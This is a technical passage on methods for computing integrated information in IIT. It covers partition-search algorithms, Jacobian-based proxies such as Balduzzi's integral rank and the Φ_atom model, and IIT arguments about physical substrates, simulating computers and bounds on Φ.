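*Fast and exact search for the partition with minimal information loss* (Hidaka and Oizumi, 2017) gives a fast, exact way to find the split that loses the least information, when loss is measured as the mutual information between the two sides. This measure is submodular, which roughly means that moving a unit into a small group raises the loss by at least as much as moving it into a larger group that contains the small one. The measure is also symmetric, meaning that swapping the two sides does not change it.

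For any function with both properties, an algorithm by the mathematician Maurice Queyranne always finds the minimum. It adds units to a growing group one at a time, in an order which guarantees that the best split separating the last two units added is the one that isolates the very last. The algorithm records the loss for that split, then merges the two units, since it no longer needs to consider separating them. It repeats the procedure with one unit fewer until only two are left, and the smallest recorded loss is the answer. The number of evaluations grows with the cube of the number of units, so 100 signals need on the order of a million. Hidaka and Oizumi also extended the method to splits into three or more parts, which takes more computation.

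However, mutual information between the sides of a split counts shared noise, so it is not a satisfactory measure of integration. Kitazono and colleagues therefore tried the algorithm on two other measures, stochastic interaction and Φ_G, in *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory* (2017). Neither is submodular, so the guarantee does not hold, but the algorithm found the correct split almost every time in their tests. They had expected it to do better on stochastic interaction, which removes more of the dependence between the sides and so is closer to mutual information, but the difference was small.

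Toker and Sommer use a different shortcut, spectral clustering, which makes no assumption about the measure. It treats the signals as a network whose links are the correlations between them, and uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from those links to suggest ways to split the network into strongly correlated groups. They compute the integration measure only for these few splits and keep the lowest value. According to Mediano, Seth and Barrett, this makes the calculation feasible for networks of hundreds of nodes. The result is exact only if the split that gives the true minimum is among those suggested. Otherwise it is too high, and in a network too large for an exhaustive search there is no way to tell by how much.

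Both shortcuts become less reliable if the search adjusts for the sizes of the parts. Barrett and Seth, following IIT 2.0, divide the loss for each cut by the smaller of the two parts' entropies. The resulting function may not be submodular, in which case Queyranne's guarantee no longer holds. For continuous signals, the result can also depend on the unit of measurement, because their entropy does. Expressing a voltage in microvolts instead of millivolts adds about 10 bits of entropy per signal, which can change the selected cut and therefore the reported value.

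## The case for using the Jacobian of a network

A recording of two units cannot always show whether one drives the other or a common source drives both. An artificial network's Jacobian can be calculated from its equations, so nobody has to infer these influences from recordings. Its entry in row i and column j is ∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ, the sensitivity of output yᵢ to input xⱼ.

The Jacobian of a trained network is exact apart from rounding, and computing it takes little compute. The software that trains networks already computes derivatives with the chain rule, which multiplies the Jacobians of successive layers, and one backward pass through the network gives one row. The Jacobian also describes the network's current state, so nobody has to put a layer of 100 units into each of its 10³⁰ states. Its entries measure influence rather than correlation, so in the two-unit system with shared noise, the Jacobian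 is the table of coupling weights regardless of the noise.

Some uses of Jacobians don't concern integration. The Jacobian lens, for example, locates concepts inside a language model and is not a proxy for Φ. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it, and Wang and Reid (2026) extended it to recurrent models in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*. *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (2023) comes closer to IIT. It treats a trained network as a bell curve centred on the network's output, with a spread equal to its typical error. It computes how much the inputs determine the outputs, using the determinant of the Jacobian at many points sampled from a region of inputs. Like IIT, this calculation covers a range of states, but it doesn't measure what is lost when the network is cut.

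Two other constructions do aim at integration. One scores the Jacobian itself, and the other uses it to predict what a cut would do.

### Transparency and integrity

*Differential Functionalism* (Balduzzi, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, proposes that Jacobians shape the structure of experience. On this hypothesis, a difference contributes to experience only if it makes a difference to something else, and experience extends only across parts connected by interactions. David Balduzzi developed the 2008 version of IIT with Tononi, but he presents the new measures as an alternative to IIT. He says they play roles analogous to those of IIT's quantities, but does not claim that they estimate Φ.

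Transparency, written ρ, measures how many independent directions of change a Jacobian transmits, and how evenly. Any matrix amounts to a rotation, a separate stretch along each axis, and another rotation. The stretch factors are the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, and

ρ = (Σ σᵢ²)² / Σ σᵢ⁴

Two equal, nonzero singular values give a transparency of 2. If one is 1 and the other is 0.1, the transparency is 1.02, because nearly everything passes along a single direction. A matrix of zeros has a transparency of 0.

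Integrity, written ι, measures how hard the network is to split. Draw a node for every input and every output, and link input j to output i with weight |Jᵢⱼ|. Taking absolute values makes an inhibitory influence connect as much as an excitatory one. Next, remove any row or column that contains only zeros, and divide each remaining weight by the square root of its row sum times its column sum. The largest singular value of the new matrix is always 1, and

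ι = 1 − (second-largest singular value)

If only one row or column remains, Balduzzi sets the second value to zero, so integrity is 1. Integrity is 0 when the links form groups with no links between them, and 1 when every output responds to the inputs in the same proportions, ignoring signs.

Integral rank is the product ρ × ι. It is high only if a network transmits many differences and also mixes them.

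The second singular value replaces a search through cuts of the graph. Each cut has a ratio, which is the weight that crosses it divided by the total weight attached to the smaller side, and h is the lowest of these ratios. Cheeger's inequality puts h between ι/2 and √(2ι), where ι is the integrity. An integrity of 0.07, for example, means that h lies between 0.035 and 0.37. These bounds are loose, and they apply to the graph of the Jacobian, not to φ_s.

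For a Jacobian with n rows and d columns, the computing time grows as n × d × min(n, d). A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs about a billion operations, which a laptop can do in seconds. Balduzzi also uses Jacobians with one column per adjustable weight. With 1,000 outputs and a billion weights, such a Jacobian has 10¹² entries and the formula gives about 10¹⁵ operations. That is a lot of computation, but it grows only in proportion to the number of weights, unlike the computation needed for φ_s.

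### Small matrices

Balduzzi gives the general results behind the first three rows of this table. The other rows follow from his definitions but do not appear in his paper.

| Rows of the matrix | Transparency | Integrity | Integral rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1), the identity | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) and (1, 1), all entries equal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1), a Hadamard matrix | 2 | 1 | 2 |
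| (1, 0) and (1, 1), one-way influence | 1.29 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| (1, ½) and (½, 1), mutual excitation | 1.22 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| (1, ½) and (−½, 1), one influence inhibitory | 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 0), each copies the other | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The identity matrix transmits both differences but doesn't mix its two channels. The all-equal matrix mixes them so thoroughly that both outputs respond only to the sum of the inputs. The Hadamard matrix differs from the all-equal matrix by a single minus sign, which makes the second output respond to the difference of the inputs instead. It therefore mixes everything without losing anything, and reaches the maximum for its size. The same effect accounts for the difference between the fifth and sixth rows, where making one of two mutual influences inhibitory raises integral rank from 0.81 to 1.33.

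Both measures ignore scale. The all-equal matrix has an integral rank of 1 whether its entries are 0.4 or 0.01, even though lowering the coupling from 0.4 to 0.01 in the two-unit system reduces the information that the past carries about the present from 0.737 bits to 0.0003 bits. In Marshall and colleagues' ring of four units, the sensitivities are more than five times greater with balanced inputs than with every unit off, but the integral rank is 0.84 in both states. The calculation also leaves out shared noise.

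Balduzzi acknowledges that the measures describe relative structure, and says that modeling differences that fade away requires weakening some connections more than others or adding an explicit model of noise. His companion preprint, *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (Balduzzi, 2026), does use the overall size of the Jacobian, but for a theory of why experiences feel good or bad. The loss of scale is a serious problem for anyone who wants a proxy for φ_s, because φ_s depends on how reliably the units constrain one another, and influences that are weak relative to the noise constrain very little.

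The gap is more surprising in the last row of the table, where two on-off units copy each other without noise. The equations of IIT 4.0 give a φ_s of 2 ibits, since each unit's state depends entirely on the other, but integral rank is zero. Balduzzi's graph contains each unit twice, once as a sender and once as a receiver, so the two influences appear as separate links with no node in common. Tegmark's earlier shortcut for linear systems draws one node per variable and an arrow for every non-zero weight, so it connects the pair in both directions.

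Integral rank can also jump when a weight reaches zero. Suppose two units act only on themselves, the first with weight 1 and the second with weight w. For any w above zero, however small, the graph has two disconnected parts and the integral rank is 0. At w = 0 the second unit is inert and drops out, so the integral rank becomes 1. Exact zeros are common in networks of relu units, whose output and derivative are both zero for any negative input. A researcher computing integral rank for such a network therefore has to decide how small a sensitivity counts as zero.

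### Where one system ends and another begins

IIT finds the borders of a system by comparing φ_s across overlapping sets of units. Balduzzi instead proposes a rule based on two Jacobians, though he calls it provisional and in need of empirical validation. The input Jacobian measures how sensitive the network's outputs are to its inputs, and he proposes it as the correlate of perceiving. The parameter Jacobian measures how sensitive the outputs are to the network's weights, and he associates it with choosing.

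Two separate networks that receive the same image show how the input and parameter Jacobians differ. Changing the image affects both networks, so their joint input Jacobian is connected. But changing a weight in one network doesn't affect the other, so their joint parameter Jacobian splits into two blocks. Balduzzi concludes that the networks' experiences, if they had any, would overlap, although the networks would remain distinct observers.

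A candidate system is a set of outputs, weights and inputs. Its neighbours differ from it by one output, one weight or one moment in time, or have an input or output boundary slightly further up or down the chain of influence. Balduzzi calls a candidate a unit if its integral rank is at least as high as that of every neighbour, and he treats units as possible subjects of experience. Two systems merge if the integral rank of the two together is at least as high as that of either alone. A candidate with a single output always scores exactly 1, so an extended system has to beat that score.

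Balduzzi tested the merging rule on pairs of small networks trained separately to recognise handwritten digits. Each network had 64 inputs, two hidden layers of 32 units and ten outputs. He fed the first hidden layer of each network into the second hidden layer of the other through fixed random weights, multiplied by a coupling strength. He compared the integral rank of the joint parameter Jacobian with the larger of the two networks' separate values, for ten pairs of networks at ten inputs each.

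| Coupling strength | Cases merged, two-way | Cases merged, one-way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or below | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| 1.5 | 5 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| 2 | 96 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| 3 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The rule therefore does not count two systems as a single subject when they exchange only weak signals. Balduzzi wanted this result, since a conversation should not make two people one. The transition is steep, but the 100 cases come from only ten independent pairs, and the coupling strength at which the transition occurs depends on how he scaled the random weights. The test shows that the rule behaves sensibly on these networks, but it provides no evidence about whether anything is experienced, or by how many subjects.

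A two-by-two matrix suggests why one-way coupling never causes a merger. Suppose that two systems each have one weight and one output, and that the first also influences the second with strength c. The parameter Jacobian has rows (1, 0) and (c, 1). Its integrity is c / (1 + c), which is not zero, but its integral rank is below 1 for every value of c, and each system alone scores 1. Systems with one-way coupling don't merge under IIT either, but there the reason is that φ_s is exactly zero.

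The copying pair does not merge under Balduzzi's rule either, although IIT treats the pair as a single irreducible system. The parameter Jacobian is connected, because each weight affects both units over two time steps. But with both weights and both starting values set to 1, the pair scores 0.59, while each unit alone scores 1.

The rule can also move a boundary outwards. Balduzzi demonstrates this with a model of an eye that looks at a signpost 2 metres away and a tree 50 metres away. When an object is in focus, light from each of its points lands on one photoreceptor. Extending the system to include the object then leaves integral rank unchanged, because both measures ignore relabelling, so the two possible boundaries tie. When the object is out of focus, its points blur together on the retina. With the tree as the only input and the eye focused on the signpost, including the tree lowers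 integral rank by 87 per cent on average, so the boundary stays at the retina. Balduzzi sees these results as support for the idea that a perceiver extends to what it sees. IIT would exclude the tree in either case, since the eye does not affect it.

### Timescales and images

The same calculation can cover a stretch of time if the Jacobian has a row for each moment's output and a column for each moment's input. A network that handles each moment separately has a diagonal Jacobian, so its integrity is zero. Mixing inputs across time raises integrity, but it also makes successive outputs more alike, which lowers transparency.

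Balduzzi examines this trade-off with moving averages. Each channel keeps a fixed fraction of its previous value and adds some of the new input, and the output is the sum of the channels. If all channels decay at the same rate, integral rank over 12 time steps peaks at 0.85, below the baseline of 1 for a single moment. The rule therefore selects an instantaneous present. With six channels that decay at widely different rates, the peak rises to about 1.4. The selected present then lasts about three times the slowest channel's timescale, or 155 steps when that timescale is 50. Balduzzi notes that timescales in the cerebral cortex vary widely, so on his account an extended present is at least possible there.

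For images, he derives exact formulas. A convolution applies the same small set of weights k, the kernel, at every position of an N × N grid. If opposite edges of the grid join up, then

ρ = (Σ |k̂(ω)|²)² / Σ |k̂(ω)|⁴

ι = 1 − max |g(ω)| over all ω ≠ 0

where k̂ is the Fourier transform of the kernel, which gives its strength at each spatial frequency ω, and g is the Fourier transform of the kernel's absolute values after scaling them to add up to 1. Transparency measures how evenly the kernel passes coarse and fine detail. Integrity measures how well it mixes the slowest variation across the grid.

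For a Gaussian blur of width s pixels on an N × N grid, integrity is approximately 1 − exp(−2π²s²/N²). A blur with a width of 2 pixels has an integrity of 0.27 on a 16 × 16 grid and 0.07 on a 32 × 32 grid. Balduzzi infers that a large system with only local connections is barely a single system, and that large systems need long-range connections to be unified.

In Balduzzi's formulas, the transparency of a Gaussian blur approaches N²/(2πs²) as the grid grows, while its integrity approaches 2π²s²/N². Their product, integral rank, therefore approaches π regardless of the width of the blur, a limit Balduzzi does not give. Integral rank is 2.7 on the smaller grid, 3.0 on the larger one, and never much above 3.1. Since it does not decline with grid size, his conclusion about local wiring rests on integrity alone. Integrity also depends on depth. On the 32 × 32 grid, it rises from 0.07 to 0.71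 after 16 successive layers of the same blur, although each layer has only local connections.

### A proxy that predicts the effect of a cut

Unlike Balduzzi's measures, the second construction involves removing a connection to see what changes. In *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks*, Mayama, Akita and colleagues (2025) stimulated cultures of rat cortical neurons over 100 sessions and computed Φ_R between pairs of electrodes. A value derived from these pairs rose in early sessions and later fell, closely following Bayesian surprise, a measure of how much new evidence changes a belief. To find a possible reason, they built a mathematical model whose measure of integration they could write down exactly.

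In the model, each unit has an average activity mᵢ between −1 and 1, an external drive hᵢ, and connections of weight Kᵢⱼ that are the same in both directions. No unit connects to itself. A fixed point is a set of activities that reproduces itself:

mᵢ = tanh(hᵢ + Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ mⱼ)

The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that flattens as its output approaches −1 or 1. Its slope at the fixed point is 1 − mᵢ², so the Jacobian has entries (1 − mᵢ²) Kᵢⱼ. Dividing each unit's fluctuations by the square root of its slope turns the Jacobian into a symmetric matrix M with the same eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …. Each eigenvalue is the factor by which a fluctuation along its eigenvector q grows or shrinks in one step. The fixed point is stable only if all the eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1.

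Small fluctuations y around the fixed point then follow

y(t+1) = M y(t) + noise

where the noise is Gaussian, independent across units and of variance s² in each. Along eigenvector k, the variance v must satisfy v = λₖ² v + s², so it settles at s² / (1 − λₖ²). Patterns whose eigenvalue is close to 1 or −1 die out slowly and fluctuate the most.

To apply a cut, set to zero every entry of M that crosses between parts, and call the result M_cut. From the same present state y, the intact system predicts a bell curve centred on M y, and the cut system predicts one of the same width centred on M_cut y. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between two such curves is half the squared distance between their centres, divided by s². Averaging over the states that the intact system visits gives

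Φ_cut = ½ Σₖ |(M − M_cut) qₖ|² / (1 − λₖ²)

in nats, which are 1.44 bits each. The noise variance has cancelled out. If the cut separates every unit from every other, M_cut is zero and the formula reduces to

Φ_atom = ½ Σₖ λₖ² / (1 − λₖ²)

which is the version that Mayama and colleagues use.

Two units that influence each other with strength 0.5 have eigenvalues 0.5 and −0.5, so Φ_atom is 0.33 nats, or 0.48 bits. At a strength of 0.9, it is 6.15 bits. Φ_atom therefore responds strongly to coupling, while integral rank is zero for this pair at any strength. These values follow from the formula above and are not in the paper by Mayama and colleagues. However, the whole system's past carries only 0.42 bits of information about its present at strength 0.5, and 2.40 bits at 0.9. Φ_atom exceeds this total for any non-zero coupling, so it breaks the upper limit that Oizumi, Amari and colleagues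 set for measures of integrated information.

The excess arises because the model deletes connections and leaves everything else unchanged. The intact system fluctuates more than its noise alone would cause, and the cut system's predictions do not account for this. Φ_G instead compares the intact system with the nearest disconnected one. *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory* describes how to find that system in the Gaussian case, by refitting both the remaining weights and the noise. Φ_G can therefore never exceed the proxy for the same cut.

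Deleting a connection is close to what IIT does when it cuts one, which is to replace the connection with noise. In *Integrated information in the thermodynamic limit* (2018), Aguilera and Di Paolo point out that this noise has an average of zero in a mean-field approximation, which replaces each input by its average, so injecting it amounts to removing the connection. Another of their papers, *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit* (2018), injects noise in the same way and then searches for the cut that makes the least difference. Mayama and colleagues always separate every unit instead of searching. Two coupled pairs of units with no connections between the pairs would have a Φ_atom of 0.96 bits at a coupling of 0.5, even though separating the pairs severs no connections. The general formula would correctly give zero for the cut between the pairs, but finding that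 cut requires a search.

The model offers an explanation of the rise and fall. Early in learning, the activities are near zero and the slopes are near 1, so stronger connections push the largest eigenvalue towards 1 and Φ_atom rises. Later, the activities approach −1 or 1, the slopes shrink, and the eigenvalue falls again. In a one-dimensional example, m = tanh(Jm), the eigenvalue equals the connection strength J until J reaches 1, then declines, reaching 0.39 at J = 1.5. Bayesian surprise in the model has 1 − λ in its denominator, so a pattern whose eigenvalue λ is near 1 raises both Bayesian surprise and Φ_atom.

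Mayama and colleagues caution that Φ_atom is not the Φ_R-based value they measured. They computed that value from recorded spikes by reducing the activity to on-off states, estimating transition probabilities for each pair of electrodes, and finding the weakest split in the resulting graph. They did not fit the model to the cultures or estimate the eigenvalues of the real networks. The derivation gives a possible mechanism for what they observed, but it does not show that the Jacobian of the cultures behaved this way or that Φ_atom would agree with Φ_R on the same network.

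### What a first-order measure cannot detect

Both constructions depend on derivatives, which measure responses to very small changes, and many machines do not respond to such changes. A threshold unit that switches on when its input passes 1 has a derivative of zero everywhere except at the threshold, where the derivative is undefined. The Jacobian of a network of such units is therefore zero in nearly every state, and so is its integral rank. If the two copying units used thresholds, their φ_s would still be 2 ibits, because the calculation of φ_s compares whole states rather than small changes.

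One could replace on-off functions with smooth ones that agree with them at 0 and 1. Exclusive or (XOR), which is on if exactly one of two inputs is on, becomes

f(x, y) = x + y − 2xy

with the derivatives 1 − 2y and 1 − 2x. At the four on-off states, each derivative is 1 or −1, which correctly shows that flipping either input flips the output. At x = y = ½, both derivatives are zero. The function is not flat there, though: moving both inputs up by 0.1 lowers it by 0.02, and moving them in opposite directions raises it by the same amount. The influence lies in the combination, which a first-order measure does not include.

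The midpoint has a natural interpretation. If x and y are the probabilities that two independent inputs are on, f is the probability that the output is on. When both are ½, changing just one of them doesn't change f, because XOR with a fair coin gives a fair coin. IIT can assign a joint effect to the two inputs even when neither has one alone, whereas the Jacobian has a column for each input but none for the pair.

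Other smooth functions match XOR equally well at the four on-off states. For (x − y)², both derivatives are zero when the inputs are equal, and 2 or −2 when they differ. For sin²(π(x + y)/2), both are zero at all four states. If both units of a two-unit network compute XOR and both are off, the integral rank is 1 with the earlier formula and 0 with these two, although all three describe the same on-off machine. The result for such a machine therefore depends on which smooth function the researcher chooses, whereas a trained network with smooth units leaves no such choice because the function is part of the network.

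Smooth units can still become insensitive to small changes in their input. Language models use attention, which gives each earlier piece of text a weight between 0 and 1, computed from a score, and passes on information from each piece in proportion to its weight. If two pieces have weights of ½ each, the sensitivity of the first weight to its own score is 0.25. If the weights are 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.0099. Balduzzi notes that when attention concentrates on one item, the derivatives through the pathway that selects the item vanish, while those through the pathway that carries its content remain. He interprets this as a difference between what is vivid in experience and what is obscure. As a measure of causal structure, however, the Jacobian assigns almost no influence to the selection when it is most decisive, because the Jacobian measures only the effects of small changes and reversing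 the selection would take a large one.

A Jacobian at one state may also give little information about nearby states. Balduzzi computed derivatives at 256 evenly spaced inputs for randomly initialised relu networks with 200 units per layer. In two-layer networks, the derivatives at neighbouring inputs were almost perfectly correlated, but in 24-layer networks they were uncorrelated and looked like random noise. He takes this as a model of a confused perceiver that has not yet learned how its inputs are related. A single Jacobian is therefore a poor sample of a deep untrained network's behaviour when measuring integration.

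### How these measures differ from integrated information

Transparency and integrity summarise the strengths of connections at one moment. They don't involve the cause state, effect state, probabilities or cut that Marshall and colleagues use to define φ_s. The proxy of Mayama and colleagues does involve a cut and compares probabilities, but only for the next state, not the previous one. By Barrett and colleagues' distinction, Φ_atom is a proxy and not an approximation, because no theorem limits how far it can be from the exact value. The same is true of integral rank if anyone uses it in place of φ_s.

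A single feed-forward layer whose weights form the Hadamard matrix has an integral rank of 2, the highest possible for two inputs and two outputs, but its φ_s is exactly zero. Balduzzi accepts this result, citing the unfolding argument of Doerig and colleagues that any recurrent network is equivalent to a feed-forward one with a copy of the network for each time step. In his scheme, loops matter only because they mix the past into the present. Defenders of IIT would answer that φ_s concerns what a set of physical units does to itself, so a chain of separate copies is a different system even if it computes the same function. This dispute is about what integration should mean, so calculating more Jacobians will not settle it.

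In IIT, complexes also cannot overlap. Balduzzi, however, allows two observers' experiences to overlap in what they both see, and his rule requires only that a system be a local maximum, so the systems it finds may overlap.

He gives several replies to the objection that gradients are too limited a basis for a theory of experience. He argues that derivatives and information are loosely related. For example, an AND gate, which is on only if both inputs are on, rules out more possibilities when it is on than when it is off, and it is also more sensitive to its inputs then. Brain stimulation experiments also estimate something close to a Jacobian by disturbing one site and recording the response at others. Digital computers have no true derivatives because they use finite sets of numbers, so he suggests treating gradients as one of several ways to describe interactions, with finite differences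 as another. Finite differences would also help with threshold units and XOR, but he does not develop measures based on them.

Balduzzi acknowledges the main limits. The analysis is first-order and local. It tracks changes in a network's values, and the values themselves matter only because they determine the state at which the Jacobian is computed. The results depend on the choice of units, time steps, inputs and outputs, so comparisons make sense only between similar models. He chose his examples to be easy to interpret, and it is still unknown whether the pattern holds for realistic networks, especially brains.

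He also says the hypothesis would fail if experience changed after a disturbance that the Jacobian maps to zero, or if a unified experience spanned parts that no first-order interaction connects. The first condition is hard to apply to a machine, because it requires knowing independently whether the machine's experience has changed. An experimenter could test it in people, who can report their experience, by stimulating the brain. However, noise in the estimated Jacobian would make a true zero hard to tell from a small sensitivity.

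## The case for computing only the exact quantity on the physical system

Measures based on the Jacobian describe a network by its equations. Those equations run on physical hardware, usually chips, and proponents of IIT hold that only the hardware is a candidate for consciousness. In their view, φ_s and Φ belong to physical units that affect one another. A number computed from a program, a weight matrix or a log of activations therefore describes the software, not the machine that runs it.

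### Simulated and physical causes

Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?*, argue that a computer simulating a human brain down to the biophysics of its neurons and synapses would not be conscious. They compare consciousness to mass. A star's mass bends space-time, but a simulation of a star doesn't bend space-time around the computer. They grant that the computer itself is as real as a brain, so what matters is how its physical parts affect one another.

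In IIT, a physical unit is something an experimenter could set to a chosen state and then observe. An artificial neuron is usually not a unit in this sense. Its activation is a number that the computer writes to memory, reads a few times and then overwrites with something unrelated. Calculating φ_s for the machine would have to start from parts that persist, such as transistors or logic gates.

When integrated information is computed on the physical system, the choice of software is nearly irrelevant. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a conventional computer would probably break down into many parts without any meaningful causal structure, whatever program it runs. If so, two language models running on the same chips don't differ in consciousness, even if a proxy ranks one above the other. But the same paper holds that a silicon brain with a causal structure very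 similar to that of a natural brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are.

### Which units count

Proponents derive exclusion, the rule that a system must have a higher φ_s than every overlapping set of units, from the claim that every experience has definite borders. Someone who sees a whole visual field doesn't also have a second experience of only its left half, even if the neurons for the left half are well integrated among themselves. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, a research proposal that Marshall, Findlay and colleagues wrote for a prize in 2025, bases exclusion on the principle that among competing entities, the one that exists is the one that exists most. The search therefore finds the set with the highest φ_s, sets it aside, and repeats with the remaining units. Barrett and colleagues point out that exclusion, unlike the other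 properties IIT starts from, is not obvious from introspection, but they consider it a reasonable assumption.

A researcher who computes a proxy for one layer of a network has chosen the system's borders by hand. The exclusion postulate requires comparing that layer with every overlapping set of units, including those that extend into other layers, the memory or a neighbouring chip. The layer could have a high φ_s and still not qualify, because an overlapping set could have a higher one.

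The choice of grain works in a similar way. An engineer can describe the same hardware as transistors, logic gates or registers, and can count time in nanoseconds or clock cycles. *Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule that the grain of each unit must be the one that maximises the system's φ_s. Smaller units allow higher values because they have more joint states. But noise lowers φ_s, and a group of noisy units may behave more reliably than its members, so a coarser grain can sometimes give a higher value.

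A coarse unit, or macro unit, can combine several small units and can update once over several of their time steps. It must also be integrated in its own right. *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* (2026) requires a macro unit to have a higher φ_s than any system that could be formed from the parts inside it. Without this condition, an engineer could group unconnected parts into blocks and get an integrated whole from units that are not themselves integrated. The paper also uses an updated φ_s to check again whether values can peak at a coarse grain. The definition of the exact quantity is still changing, so anyone who reports a value has to say which version they computed.

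### Why one-way influence gives zero

Take a chain of three units in which A affects B, B affects C, and nothing affects A. One cut severs A's inputs from B and C. A has no such inputs, so the cut doesn't change the probability of any next state. The ratio p(e | s) / p_cut(e | s) is therefore 1, so its logarithm and the loss are both 0. The cause side gives the same result. No loss can be lower than zero, so this cut is the minimum partition and φ_s is zero.

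Every feed-forward network allows such a cut, however many layers it has and however strong its connections are, because its first units receive nothing from the rest. The one-way ring of six noisy units described by Albantakis and colleagues has a φ_s of 1.74 ibits, but removing any one of its connections would turn it into a chain and reduce φ_s to zero.

The φ_s of zero for feed-forward systems applies to physical units with one-way connections. It doesn't automatically apply to a machine running a feed-forward program, because the machine's circuits contain loops. A recurrent program also doesn't make the machine running it integrated. If some part of a chip sends signals but never receives any, the whole chip has a φ_s of zero regardless of the network it is computing.

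### A computer of 117 units

In the preprint *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) applied the theory to a system of four on-off units, P, Q, R and S, and to a 117-unit computer that simulates it. Four of the computer's units, the data units, hold the simulated states of P, Q, R and S, while the program and instruction registers hold the system's transition table. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects among several signals, combines the current state with the table to produce the next state. Buffers hold the result until a clock lets the data units change. Each simulated step takes the computer eight updates, but apart from this delay it reproduces the system's sequence of states indefinitely.

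The four original units form a single complex. Marshall and colleagues describe its Φ as high for its size, without giving a figure. The computer as a whole has a φ_s of zero. Across its states, it breaks up into 24 small complexes, each with few distinctions, few relations and a Φ of at most 6.

The computer's 117 on-off units have about 1.7 × 10³⁵ joint states, too many to search exhaustively. But zero integrated information is much easier to establish than a positive value, because one cut that removes no influence is enough. For example, a clock that drives the other units and receives nothing back would allow such a cut. The computer's bottlenecks, where influence has to pass through a few central parts, also permit shortcuts in the search for smaller complexes.

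Findlay and colleagues then changed the function by replacing the original system with four units that follow Rule 110, a simple rule for updating a row of cells. The new system's causal structure differed substantially from the original's, but the computer's causal structure stayed much the same when it simulated the new system. According to IIT, then, systems that perform the same function can differ in experience, and a computer's experience may change little when its function changes.

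One could object that we should describe the computer as only its four data units, changing once every eight updates, rather than as 117 units. If we switch on the unit that stands for P at the start of a cycle, all four respond as the original units would, because the computer looks up the answer in the original's table. Under this description, the computer has the original's transition probabilities and would therefore have the same φ_s.

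The condition on macro units rules this out. The four data units influence one another only through the multiplexer, the buffers and the stored table, and a macro unit that included these parts would have to be integrated internally. Marshall and colleagues report that the units the theory permits don't match the functions they would have to perform, and that the bottlenecks prevent a high-Φ complex at coarse grains too. The conclusion about the computer therefore depends as much on the rule for macro units as on the formula for φ_s.

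They argue that the same design could simulate a system of any size while keeping its own causal structure simple. They limit the conclusion to classical von Neumann machines, which fetch program and data from memory and process them through central components. Large neural networks mostly run on graphics processors, which have thousands of arithmetic circuits working in parallel. These processors may fragment as well, but someone would have to analyse their circuits to show it.

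### Architecture and upper bounds

When a system is too large for an exact calculation, as with the computer, proponents look for features of the wiring that rule out a large complex, such as one-way paths, separate modules and bottlenecks. They apply the same reasoning to the cerebellum. People can lose it without losing consciousness, even though it has more neurons than the cortex. Proponents argue that it is unlikely to belong to the brain's main complex because its circuits are mostly modular and feed-forward. Such arguments are much better at showing that integrated information is low than that it is high, because a high value requires that every possible cut damage the system.

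In 2024, Zaeemzadeh and Tononi proved upper bounds on the integrated information of distinctions and relations, and so on Φ. *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (Mayeux, 2026) reports that they also found when a single mechanism reaches its limit and showed that mechanisms with shared parts cannot all do so at once. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi conjectured that dense, grid-like networks are the best candidates for high values. The upper bound for N units grows roughly as N² × 2^(2^N). For 20 units, it has more than 315,000 digits, so it excludes almost no values that anyone would want to exclude.

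An upper bound also does not show whether any system comes near it. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi constructed transition tables with very large values, but did not show that the systems satisfied exclusion. A set of units could have a very large sum of distinctions and relations but less system integrated information than one of its own subsets, in which case IIT would not count it as a conscious system.

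### A ring with a proven lower bound

Mayeux's preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, gives the first lower bound on Φ for a family of systems of growing size. Each system is a ring of N on-off units. At each step, every unit computes the XOR of its own state and those of its next two clockwise neighbours, so it switches on if an odd number of the three are on. The results hold for every N of at least 8 that is not divisible by 3.

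XOR makes the effect of a cut easy to calculate. If a cut replaces one of a unit's three inputs with noise, the unit becomes as likely to be on as off, whatever the other two inputs are. The probability of its correct next state falls from 1 to ½, a loss of 1 ibit. The total loss from a cut, in ibits, is therefore the number of units that lose an input.

Mayeux proves that the minimum partition of the whole ring always affects at least four units, so φ_s is at least 4 ibits. Every smaller set of units has a φ_s below 4 because leaving out a unit creates a gap, and a cut that starts at the gap affects only one unit while severing many possible connections. The whole ring is therefore a complex in every state.

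The condition that N not be divisible by 3 concerns the cause side. When it holds, each state has exactly one possible predecessor. In a ring of 21 units, every state that can occur has four possible predecessors, so none can have a probability above ¼ and the cause-side values shrink. The proof doesn't cover this case, so the theorem no longer applies if one unit is added to a ring of 20.

The bound on Φ applies only when all units are on. Any run of three or more neighbouring units then contributes a distinction. All runs that contain a given unit overlap on it, so any two or more of them form a relation. The number of runs grows with the square of N, and the number of relations doubles with each additional run. The result is

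Φ ≥ 2^⌊N²/8⌋ × 2^(−N) / (2N) − 1

where ⌊N²/8⌋ is N²/8 rounded down.

| Units in the ring | Lower bound on Φ |
|---|---|
| 13 | 8.8 |
| 14 | 35.6 |
| 16 | about 2,000 |
| 20 | about 2.7 × 10⁷ |
| 40 | about 1.8 × 10⁴⁶ |

For 11 units or fewer, the bound is negative and therefore useless. It is also deliberately crude. For 20 units, the proof uses 81 runs that share a unit, and counting all of their relations would raise the bound to about 6 × 10¹⁶. Mayeux had conjectured that Φ grows even faster, doubly exponentially, but abandoned the idea because only runs of neighbours seem to form distinctions. He confirmed this pattern by exhaustive calculation for rings of 8, 10, 11 and 13 units.

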